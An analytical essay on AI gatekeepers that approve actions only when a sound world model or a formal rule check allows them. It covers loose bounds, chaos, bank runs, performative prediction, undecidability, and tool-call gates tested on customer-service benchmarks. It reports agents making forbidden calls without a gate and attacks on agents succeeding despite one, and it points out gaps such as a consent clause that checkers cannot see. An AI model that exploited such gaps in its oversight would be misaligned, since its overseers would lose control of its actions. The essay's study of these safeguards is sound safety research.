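
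1. The gatekeeper refuses an AI's action because it depends on an activity that nobody has modelled well, or a person has to approve the action by hand, which takes time and money.
2. People who put their activity into a standard form get approval sooner and more cheaply.
3. Others follow, and organisations redesign forms, contracts and jobs around the standard.
4. Functions that the old arrangement served, but that nobody had recorded, disappear.
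5. The model's forecasts improve, and the improvement looks like evidence that the activity was suitable for modelling all along.

The first step can lead to the second even when everyone is honest. An operator whose bound on harm is too high can try to lower it with a better model, one that rules out events that can't happen. But no sound model can bring the bound below the real worst case. If the real worst case exceeds the limit, further research won't get the policy approved. The operator then has to find another policy, relax the limit or change the activity, which can make the real worst case less severe.

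American finance supplies a precedent for the second step. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. According to MacKenzie, options traders known as market makers gained an exemption for their hedges (holdings that offset the risk of their options), provided they stayed close to the ratio given by the Black–Scholes model. Traders who followed the model could borrow more, which made one of its least realistic assumptions true for them.

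The grain trade offers a precedent for the third step. Farmers in the American Midwest once shipped wheat in sacks that remained their property until the final buyer took them. MacKenzie, drawing on the historian William Cronon, describes how railway cars and steam-powered elevators replaced the sacks and mixed one farmer's grain with another's. The bushel changed from a unit of volume to a unit of weight so that scales in the elevators could measure it. Inspectors sorted the grain into grades such as "No. 2 white winter wheat", which was sound but not clean enough to be No. 1. Buyers in Chicago could then trade wheat before it was harvested, and they no longer knew or needed to know who had grown it.

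### A clinic that orders by telephone

In an invented case, a rural clinic gets its insulin from a regional depot, where an AI plans the deliveries. The gatekeeper passes a plan only if every clinic is certain to receive what it orders that week. The depot can supply 1,000 packs. Fifteen other clinics order on a standard form that allows at most 60 packs each, so their orders can total no more than 900. The rural clinic orders by telephone, usually about 50 packs but sometimes 200. A sound model has to allow for 200, which brings the possible total to 1,100, so the gatekeeper rejects every plan that includes the rural clinic.

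The depot's manager could stock another 100 packs, though some would expire unused. She could have someone approve the clinic's orders by hand. Or she could pay an analyst to find out why they jump. The analyst might find that they jump in September, when fruit pickers arrive for the harvest, and write a tighter model that allows 200 packs that month and 60 in other months. That would solve the problem except in September, when the clinic may really need 200 packs and the total may reach 1,100.

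The manager's easiest option is to send the clinic the form. Once the clinic signs, the total cannot exceed 960 packs, and the plans pass.

The clinic now has to order by noon on Thursday, using product codes, so the receptionist does it instead of the nurse. The nurse used to lend insulin to the clinic in the next valley when it ran low, but the contract forbids clinics to lend one another stock, because a loan would make their stock differ from the model's predictions. When snow was coming, she would also ring the driver and ask him to come a day early. Nobody wrote these habits down, so nobody weighs them against the benefits of the form, and the manager doesn't know that she has abolished them.

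In September the clinic orders 60 packs of insulin, receives all 60 and turns fruit pickers away. The specification covers only what clinics order, so the depot's records show no failures that month. The depot's forecasts are also more accurate than ever. Part of the improvement is real, because the clinic orders more regularly than before. The rest appears because the depot compares its forecasts with orders, which don't include the insulin the pickers needed.

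A better specification could count the patients whom clinics turn away. But someone would first have to know about the pickers, and the nurse, who does know, no longer speaks to the depot. The harm may also not show at once. For a few years the nurse may make up for what the form leaves out by driving to the hospital pharmacy in her own car, much as the first spruces drew on the soil of the old forest, but a successor who has only ever known the form may not think to do this.

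The form also has real benefits. The other fifteen clinics no longer risk having one telephone call empty the depot, and written orders are less likely to be misunderstood than spoken ones.

The pressure can also grow without anybody increasing it. Suppose a larger depot serves 100 clinics that order by telephone. The staff who approve those orders by hand cost £200,000 a year, which the depot divides equally among the clinics that telephone, so each pays £2,000. If changing to the form would cost a clinic £5,000 a year in extra work, none will change just to save money. But each clinic that changes leaves the rest paying more, and once fewer than 40 still telephone, each pays over £5,000. If the depot can persuade 61 clinics to change, perhaps because their orders were already simple, the other 39 will save money by following. The last to change are likely to be the clinics whose patients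 fit the form least well.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that gates are hard to avoid. If the rural clinic can buy its insulin from another depot that still takes orders by phone, it can largely ignore the form. The clinic loses that freedom if the law requires a gatekeeper, if insurers refuse to cover an ungated system, or if one depot serves the whole region. Davidad's 2022 plan would have gone much further, with a single top-level policy that delegated narrow, short-lived tasks to other systems. There would be no way around that policy for the activities it governed. As a safeguard, stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy, and on where the world was heading without it, before deciding collectively whether to deploy it. The clinic could object at that point. But davidad wanted the policy to work at a high level of abstraction, and a report written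 at that level might well not mention groups such as fruit pickers.

People also resist. Scott remarks that trees, unlike taxpayers, aren't political actors, yet even in the scientific forests villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood. Clinics can complain to a newspaper or a member of parliament, though pickers who leave in October probably won't. The people who run gatekeepers may also anticipate the problem. MacKenzie and Bamford point out in *Counterperformativity* that people in finance can often anticipate the effects of using a model, and they give a case in which people in finance adopted a family of models to make the world it described less likely. A depot that foresaw the pressure could keep some stock outside the gatekeeper's control for requests that don't fit any form.

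The other assumption is that reshaping an activity costs the decision-maker less than improving the model. Suppose a better model would cost the larger depot £300,000 a year to build and maintain, while moving all 100 clinics to the form would cost the clinics a total of £500,000 a year. The better model is cheaper overall, but the depot has a reason to send the form because the clinics would pay for it.

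Better AI could weaken this assumption by making models much easier to build. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) accepts Scott's account of why states needed standard metrics, and asks whether language models could now make human meaning legible at scale. An AI that listened to the nurse's calls might learn about the harvest without anybody designing a form. But a critic in the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues expects that, even with a great deal of AI labour, most of the difficulty will lie in getting a model that predicts the world well. If the critic is right, forms will stay attractive because modelling will still be hard.

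Some institutions might want the forms even if models took no effort to build. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) argues that people who rely on the record of an AI-assisted decision must be able to tell who had authority to approve it and within what limits. It recommends building working environments that keep such records readable. That is reasonable, because if a patient dies after a missed delivery, an inquiry can do more with a dated order and a named approver than with a nurse's memory of a telephone call. So the depot would have a reason to keep its form even after an AI learned to understand the nurse perfectly.

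## How far sound models can reach

A sound model has to allow for rare orders as well as usual ones, which is why the rural clinic got into trouble over an order it seldom placed. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses such models to answer the objection that nobody can predict the world exactly. Ammann's example is a model that places a temperature below 50 degrees without giving an exact figure. If the temperature does stay below 50, a verifier can base a proof on that bound.

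A gatekeeper can suit a domain that nobody can predict exactly, provided its model isn't so loose that the gatekeeper blocks nearly every useful action.

### What a loose model costs

Suppose the limit on harm is 1 per cent, and the best sound model puts the probability of harm from an action between 0.2 and 40 per cent. The verifier must use the upper figure, so the gatekeeper refuses. If the true probability is 0.3 per cent, the refused action was within the limit. Research that narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 5 per cent would remove most of the uncertainty, but the gatekeeper would still refuse because the upper figure would still exceed 1 per cent.

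*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, proves that the most permissive sound guard accepts an action only if the action would be acceptable in every world that fits what the guard has observed. The guard may therefore refuse an action that would do no harm in the actual world.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) compares the risk that can be certified from logs with the true risk. It presents a filter that sits between an AI agent and its surroundings and blocks some of the agent's actions. The first test used a grid of 49 squares, with nine unsafe squares in the middle, on which the agent's moves sometimes slipped. Baheri and Wei had built the grid themselves, so they could work out the true risk. After 12,000 logged runs, their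 method certified that any agent behind the filter had at most a 7.2 per cent chance of entering the unsafe squares within 16 moves. The true figure for the worst possible agent was 0.9 per cent. To get that certificate, the filter had to forbid about half of the available moves.

For the same filter, the certified bound on risk fell from 18.9 per cent with 3,000 runs to 2.3 per cent with 120,000. The agent still reached its goal, because the forbidden moves blocked off the hazard but left a route around it.

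In a second test, on a simulated file system, the filter forbade only 4.2 per cent of the possible actions, and a competent agent still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Another filter treated the frequencies in the logs as exact. Because the logs contained no disasters, it certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then did harm in every trial. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same two dangers in learned models, whose errors can make a safety filter too conservative or overconfident. It proposes estimating the error during operation and correcting for it.

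Baheri and Wei's method needs a list of everything each action could lead to, which logs can't supply. Including outcomes that can't happen only loosens the bound, but omitting even one that can happen invalidates the guarantee. An engineer can write this list for a file system, where a delete command has few possible results, but nobody could write one for a rent increase with the same confidence.

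A refusal can also do harm. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how vehicles move. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could have driven over, which may cause a collision from behind. The harm is slower in a housing office, where a family stays in a hostel if the gatekeeper refuses its allocation.

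### A screen for dangerous viruses

Andrew Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. He points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann agrees that predicting how many times a patient will cough would require a simulation on that scale, but she thinks a guarantee that the virus can't infect anyone needs much less. A program would pair every protein that the virus's genes code for with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres to see whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If no pair allows entry, she concludes, the virus isn't virulent.

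The same test would block some useful gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Ammann proposes a second safeguard that would allow some of these therapies. Laboratories would look for an antibody against each protein that the test flags, and synthesis companies would refuse only those sequences for which no antibody works. She concedes that this is beyond present capabilities.

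The test is sound only if it covers every way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar, so a program that paired proteins only with other proteins might pass influenza as harmless. A virologist would spot this omission at once, but another might involve something no virologist yet knows about.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests a gatekeeper that doesn't have to model biology at all. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, he describes a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, so the gatekeeper only has to check whether a sequence is on the list. This is an extreme over-approximation because it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. A biologist with a harmless new sequence has to wait for the board to approve it.

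### Errors that grow

Ammann excludes domains dominated by chaos, and a short calculation shows why. Let d₀ be the error in measuring a system's present state. In a chaotic system, the gap between forecast and reality at first grows roughly as

d(T) = d₀ · exp(λT)

where T is the time ahead and λ is the rate of growth. If the guarantee can tolerate an error of 1, the forecast is good for a time

T = ln(1/d₀) / λ

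With d₀ = 0.01, that is 46 hours if λ is 0.1 per hour, but 4.6 hours if λ is 1 per hour. Better instruments help little. Measuring ten times more precisely adds 23 hours in the slower system and 2.3 hours in the faster one, and the next tenfold improvement adds only the same amount.

Dickson's main objections include the need for complete measurements. Ammann replies that a model can start from a range of possible states instead of one exact state. This keeps the model sound, but in a chaotic system the range widens exponentially. Eventually the model can rule out almost no outcomes, so the gatekeeper refuses nearly every action.

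Chaos limits how far ahead a guarantee can reach, but some gatekeepers don't need to look far. If a backup controller can bring a system to safety within an hour, the verifier needs to look only a little more than an hour ahead, so 4.6 hours is more than enough. Engineers also design many systems so that errors shrink. A thermostat that keeps returning a room to 20 degrees makes λ negative, so an error in the starting temperature soon stops mattering.

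Short horizons don't help when nobody can undo an action and its effects take years to appear, as with releasing a new species of fish into a lake or closing a village school. Ecologists therefore face this difficulty as much as economists do, although it isn't clear that a labour market has anything like a single growth rate λ to measure.

### People who move together

Ammann's condition that individual choices average out fails when people's choices are even weakly correlated. If 10,000 people choose independently, their average varies a hundredth as much as one person's behaviour. If the correlation between any two people's behaviour is 0.1, the average varies about a third as much as one person's, which is about as much as the average of ten independent people.

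Households' demands for electricity also move together, since people turn up the heating on the same cold evenings. But an engineer can measure the temperature and include it in the model, along with the day of the week and the times of big football matches. Most of the remaining variation comes from differences between individual households, such as when each one boils a kettle, and these average out.

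In a bank run, depositors share an expectation about what the others will do. Suppose a bank can pay out 20 per cent of its deposits at short notice. If all depositors expect withdrawals to stay below that limit, they can leave their money where it is, and they turn out to be right. If they all expect withdrawals to exceed it, each has a reason to get to the bank first, and the resulting rush confirms their expectation. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built a well-known model with these two outcomes in 1983.

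The bank's accounts don't determine whether depositors will stay calm or run. A sound model has to allow for both, so the gatekeeper can't approve an action that is safe only if depositors stay calm. Long records don't help much either, because withdrawals may look almost independent until the day of the run. Governments dealt with the problem largely by insuring deposits, which took away most of the reason to run without requiring a better forecast of depositors' behaviour.

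Failures cluster in physical systems too. An ice storm can bring down many power lines at once, and the loss of one line can overload the next. But engineers can write down how the load shifts from line to line, and people's expectations don't make an ice storm worse.

### People who respond to the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. The usual example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the older data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately kept inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment would fade.

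A model can fit past data very well and still fail as soon as a gatekeeper relies on it to approve a new policy. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws a similar distinction for engineers. A car's model may have learned that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility itself changes the risk. Yu's (2026) survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, also holds that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe.

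Economists tried to answer Lucas's objection by modelling things they hoped would stay fixed under a new policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The builders of a gatekeeper could do the same, but their model would be sound only if those things did stay fixed. They could instead allow for every response people might make, which tends to produce the loose bounds that lead to refusals.

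Baheri and Wei's certificate covers every agent behind the filter, but only under the assumption that the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it. A file system does, but a trade union may respond quite differently to a rota once it learns that an AI drew it up.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of forecasts that change what they forecast. In their opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which alters its decisions, which alters the data again. They prove that this cycle settles down if

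ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best settings, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the settings or the data change. If ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last. Once ε reaches γ/β, retraining may never settle. In an extreme example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

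A model that has settled is performatively stable, which means it is the best model for the data that it helps to produce. Its predictions may still have widened a gap between groups. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples concerns a biased coin, but the same formulas could describe a school that predicts which pupils will pass an exam, where teachers give more help to pupils with high predictions. Suppose that 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would pass if every pupil received the same prediction. The school's first model predicts those pass rates, teachers act on the predictions, and the rates move to 74 and 26 per cent. After a few more rounds of retraining, the model predicts 75 and 25 per cent, and exactly those proportions pass.

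An auditor who compared this model's predictions with the results would find no error, and a runtime monitor would have nothing to detect. Yet using the model produced a fifth of the gap between the two groups. The model with the smallest average squared error widens the gap further. It predicts rates of 83 and 17 per cent, and acting on those predictions moves the real rates to about 77 and 23 per cent. The predictions overstate the gap, but their average squared error is still the smallest because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

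Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if people react only weakly to a model's predictions, the stable model is close to the one with the smallest error. But a small error, though good for the forecaster, may not help the pupils. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the real outcomes, and questions whether such predictors are valuable. A close match between forecasts and results is therefore weaker evidence for a world model in a school than on a power grid, because the school may have come to match the model by acting on its forecasts.

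### What no general method can decide

Other limits come from logic and would remain even with perfect data. Engineers describe a grid with switches, or a room with a thermostat, as a hybrid system, in which some quantities change smoothly while others jump. The basic safety question is whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state. If the only smoothly changing quantities are clocks, an algorithm can always answer this question. In the 1990s, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of that kind.

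In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves related results about programs. In his setting, an AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit. Every entry in the gatekeeper's rulebook comes with finite evidence that a machine can check.

Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable rulebook covering every program that never performs a forbidden action must also cover some programs that do. For example, a program might work on a puzzle and perform the forbidden action only if it finds a solution. Showing that this program is safe would also show that the puzzle has no solution, and no method can show that for every unsolvable puzzle. Violations are easier to confirm, since anyone who runs the program and sees the forbidden action has proof. Two other rules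 are that a program's output must not depend on a secret and that a program must eventually answer every request. For each of these, no checkable rulebook can cover exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violating ones.

He also shows how to write a safe program that a given sound rulebook will fail to certify. The program searches for its own safety certificate and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program never performs the action and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence. A time limit makes every case decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the program is allowed to run.

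Pérez-Acle states that none of this makes gatekeeping hopeless or shows that deployed agents fail. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, but the list can omit any number of other safe programs. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel already works this way, admitting small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. Hard cases also seem rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs. Among those whose safety he could determine, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one.

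These results apply to thermostats and short programs too, so they can't explain why social life in particular should be hard to model. The theorem also treats the forbidden action as a fixed event, so it has no bearing on whether anyone can define harm. Omohundro answers general worries about complexity by arguing that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, instead of having to verify whatever system happens to exist.

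### Doubts about physical models

Several critics think sound models will fail well before they reach social life. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so most of the danger would remain even with perfect software. He also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof. Ammann would tie the certificate to the machine cryptographically, though she grants that people would then have to trust the hardware. She answers the broader complaint that nobody has models this good by saying that AI can help experts write them. Dickson expects that help to come too late, because he thinks modelling is harder to automate than proving.

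Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks the gatekeeper design mostly replaces one problem with another. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says its advocates still have to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He compares demanding proof that synthesised DNA is safe for humans to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also argues that the weights of a large neural network are far too complex to verify. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but says the guarantees concern the world model and don't require reasoning about the weights.

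Hatfield-Dodds replied in the discussion below her article that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations were feasible. He called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection isn't convincing, because the guarantee holds only if the model does, and the monitor checks for signs that it doesn't. His claim about over-approximations looks too strong after Baheri and Wei's experiments, which produced bounds that are useful and, under their assumptions, sound. But their grid has 49 squares and their file system has 96 combinations of state and action, so he could still be right about systems as large as a hospital.

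The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where new kinds of things keep turning up. A proof would require a perfect account of what the system's model leaves out. A driverless car has to deal with toddlers, kangaroos, and kinds of personal transport invented after its designers built the model. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he treats safety as a process of detecting anomalies and near misses and continually redesigning the system.

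Ammann answered that a specification can name the states to avoid in one setting without defining safety in general. Another writer, whose article on cars Dietterich had criticised, accepted his claim about open worlds but thought it was still possible to guarantee that a car won't itself cause an accident. Dietterich then suggested calling this provable safety "modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. That leaves little disagreement about cars, and Dietterich's phrase describes well what any gatekeeper can offer.

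A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of Dalrymple's plan finds it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thinks the approach would have to achieve roughly that much to be useful. In the same discussion, people considered whether a world model would have to include every undiscovered flaw in a computer's software. One answer was that a gatekeeper could judge actions instead of whole systems, so it would only have to show that the next action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, not that there are no flaws.

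In the factory, this might mean proving that a robot arm won't enter a space where a person could be standing, but proving nothing about what the finished robots will do in people's homes. That guarantee would be worth having, but it is much less than the commenter asked for. The commenter also wanted researchers to build small prototypes early, and one of the explanation's two authors later said the lack of prototypes was their main concern about the approach.

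### Where people differ from power lines

Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Dietterich mostly discuss viruses, landers and cars. The needless refusals, growing errors, clustered failures and undecidable questions they raise are problems in engineering as well as economics. These problems make it doubtful that gatekeepers will cover the whole physical world, but they don't show that social systems in particular are out of reach.

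People can react to the gatekeeper's model, which makes them harder to model than power lines. A conductor heats up according to the current it carries, whatever the model predicts. Landlords, depositors and teachers act partly on what they expect others to do and what they expect the gatekeeper to approve. They can also respond in ways nobody has tried before, so a list of responses drawn from past records may be incomplete however long the records are.

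This only roughly separates physical domains from social ones. A hacker who obtains a grid's world model can search it for a case the engineers left out, and the grid then presents the same difficulty as a housing market. Household electricity demand on an ordinary evening results entirely from human decisions, but it hardly depends on the electricity company's forecast.

People also differ from power lines in that designing for verification, as Omohundro advises, can harm their interests. Engineers may pay more for a valve whose safety is easier to prove, but the valve it replaces has no interests to harm. When the depot made its orders easier to verify, the nurse had to stop lending insulin to the next valley.

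## Whether rules can be checked without predicting people

Landlords, depositors and teachers are hard to model because a sound model has to allow for everything they might do next. But many rules in tax codes, company policies and contracts don't depend on what anyone does next. Suppose the housing office has a rule that a family with a disabled child goes ahead of a family without one. To check whether an AI has followed it, a program needs the two applications and the AI's ranking. It doesn't need to predict how landlords will respond, because the AI has kept or broken the rule before any landlord hears of the decision.

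A rule check takes a proposed action a, the present facts s and the record h of what has happened so far, and returns a verdict:

D(a, s, h) ∈ {allow, deny}

Unlike a world model, D does not describe what may happen next. The argument for a natural limit relies on the claim that people can build sound models only where the science is settled, and that claim does not obviously apply to D.

### Law written as code

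Tax and benefit law is a good place to start because much of it is arithmetic with exceptions. The French tax office publishes the code that computes income tax, but according to *Catala* (2022), a paper in French about a programming language for legal texts, only the person who wrote an expression in that code can tell which article of law it implements. The paper adds that the United States still computes income tax with a program written in the assembly language of a 1960s computer.

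In Catala, programmers write the code next to the legal text it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. The language also follows the way statutes are drafted, with a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. *Catala* (2021), the paper that introduced the language, describes a complete formalisation of French family benefits, which depend on a household's income and its number of dependent children. The formalisation takes about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its developers compared it with OpenFisca, a simulator of French taxes and benefits, and found that OpenFisca had missed a rule in the Social Security Code that lifts the income cap for families with one child in the overseas territories.

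*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, a related project that gives the tax office's own code an exact mathematical meaning. Mlang's developers validated it against the office's private tests, and the office was moving its production system to Mlang when the paper appeared.

Neither project forecasts what a family or a taxpayer will do. A 2015 reform lowered family benefits for wealthier households. A gate built on the Catala code could stop an AI from paying a household the wrong amount under the reform, but it couldn't determine whether the reform led anyone to work less or have fewer children.

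### Amazon's check on chatbot answers

Company policies are less orderly than tax law, but Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates them into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, describes the design. A language model splits a policy document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules, which people can then inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. A solver, a program that works out what a set of formulas implies, then tests whether the answer follows from the rules. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree.

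The paper's worked example is a park's admission policy. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says she can't afford it. The solver finds that she can, because buying $15 of credit for $9 and using it towards the fee brings the cost of her visit to $35.34 with tax. Two Claude models had judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver only had to check whether the rules allowed her to use the credit this way, not predict whether she would buy it.

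Amazon's own performance figures come from 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had corrected. The service approved 10 of 558 wrong answers and 169 of 1,131 right ones, so about one in eighteen of the answers it approved was wrong. An and colleagues report 99.4 per cent "soundness", which is the share of all decisions that did not approve a wrong answer. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent.

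The Amazon Web Services announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in the paper's test the service detected 15 per cent of the correct responses.

An and colleagues defend the low approval rate on the grounds that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. This is fair, but the service still rejects many good answers, as a gatekeeper with a loose world model does. The service's rejections come largely from the difficulty of translating ordinary language into logic, so better language models may well reduce them, though they wouldn't let anyone predict what landlords will do next year.

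AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns findings rather than blocking anything itself, and the customer decides what to do with them.

### Gates on what agents do

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format, such as to cancel a booking or send a payment. A program can read a tool call far more easily than a paragraph of advice. Amazon also sells a gate for tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how the gate turns plain-language rules into Cedar, a language for writing permissions, and allows or denies each call before it reaches the tool.

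Researchers have built many such gates, which differ mainly in what they prove and where they still rely on a language model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares several. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents but uses a language model to reason over them while the agent works. VeriGuard proves in advance that its policy code meets a formal contract, then uses a language model to match the agent's data to that code. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then a checker, then a proof that the two agree. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a second language model to check whether the rules match the policy's meaning, and an ordinary program to look for contradictions.

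Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) report one of the most thorough tests in *LEANGUARD*. They took the written policies for airline, retail and telecom customer service from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A rule can refer to the previous relevant event, to something that happened at least once, or to a condition that has held since some event, all of which concern the past. The gate allows a call if at least one rule permits it, no rule prohibits it, every requirement holds, and every fact the rules need is available. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's verdict matches the logical meaning of the rules for every possible history.

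Five fairly small language models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a customer's records when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it. When the gate reported which rule the agent had broken, the agent completed 70.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 72.7 per cent without a gate, a difference that could easily be chance.

The rules cover refunds, ownership and consent, which are clearly social matters, and Sankar and colleagues enforced them without modelling how customers behave. I think this refutes the idea that only physical systems suit formal checks.

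The guarantee still assumes that the gate reads accurate records and that every consequential call passes through it. Sankar and colleagues also formalised only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. On a second benchmark, attackers try to trick the agent, and some attacks cause harm through what the agent tells the customer. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2 per cent of episodes with the gate and 41.0 per cent without it. The gate had no permission to allow changes in that test. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

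### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked readers to imagine a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning, but somebody has to decide the cases around it. Hart later called this open texture. Lon Fuller, also a legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial.

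Hart traced the problem to two limits on lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully settled what they want. When a child first brings an electric toy car to the park, somebody has to choose between keeping the park quiet and letting children have fun, and the people who wrote the rule against vehicles may never have considered that choice.

A program can easily enforce "if x is a vehicle, x may not enter". Somebody still has to tell it whether x is a vehicle and whether to make an exception for an ambulance.

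An insurer's manual can contain both rules that a program can check and rules that require predictions about people. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* reproduces a set of car insurance guidelines. One excludes any vehicle that doesn't have four wheels, which a program can check from the vehicle's records. Another allows the insurer to demand a doctor's report if a driver has a condition that might affect their ability to drive safely. Applying that guideline takes judgement and a forecast about the driver. Family courts face the same problem on a larger scale when they must act in a child's best interests. A gate can check that a doctor completed the report, but it then enforces the paperwork instead of the judgement.

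Amazon's demonstration also shows how a translation can go wrong. Under one extracted rule, a driver is an acceptable risk if and only if they have two or fewer violations. Read literally, this would accept a new customer with no violations and five accidents, who is ineligible under the manual. AWS warns that the extraction is probabilistic and strongly advises customers to edit the results.

Even a perfect rule needs correct facts. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a pupil says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji and Wang (2026) try to isolate this problem by having a language model estimate the probability that each relevant fact holds and a separate logic program work out what the policy implies. On a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests,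 their system cut the share of unsafe requests that a model complied with from 22.0 to 0.5 per cent. The logic program makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the system still depends on a language model for the facts.

Engineers of physical systems have the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a guard on a self-driving car usually needs machine learning just to detect other vehicles. They treat both social norms and physical limits as constraints a guard can enforce once it has a model of its surroundings.

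Establishing a fact about the past is often hard, but it's a different kind of problem from forecasting. A school that doubts a doctor's note can ring the surgery before it accepts the homework, but a housing office can't check what landlords will do next year because it hasn't happened yet.

### What happened to one clause

The airline policy in τ²-bench requires an agent to list the details of an action and get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Yu and colleagues compiled this policy into a gate, and the clause turned out to leave much undecided.

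Suppose a customer wants to change her flight and add a bag. The agent describes both changes and she says yes once. The clause doesn't specify whether her yes covers both. Yu and colleagues decided that it covers only the first change, so the agent has to ask again before making the second. On this reading, 66.3 per cent of the changes that an ungated agent made broke at least one of the rules they tested. If one yes covers everything the agent announced, the figure is 36.8 per cent. With the gate, it is 2.6 per cent on either reading. A Claude model that they used to audit the results took the looser reading. Yu and colleagues, not the airline, chose the stricter one. They think the wording favours it, and they may be right.

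Their independent checker also leaves out the clause's duty to list the details, because no program can check it from the record. Listing the details makes the customer's consent informed. An agent could skip this and only ask "Shall I go ahead?", and the checker would still count the customer's yes, although she may not know what she has agreed to.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a policy into yes-or-no questions for an independent reviewer that sees the whole conversation. One question is whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the customer confirmed them. This restores the missing half of the clause by having the reviewer judge it.

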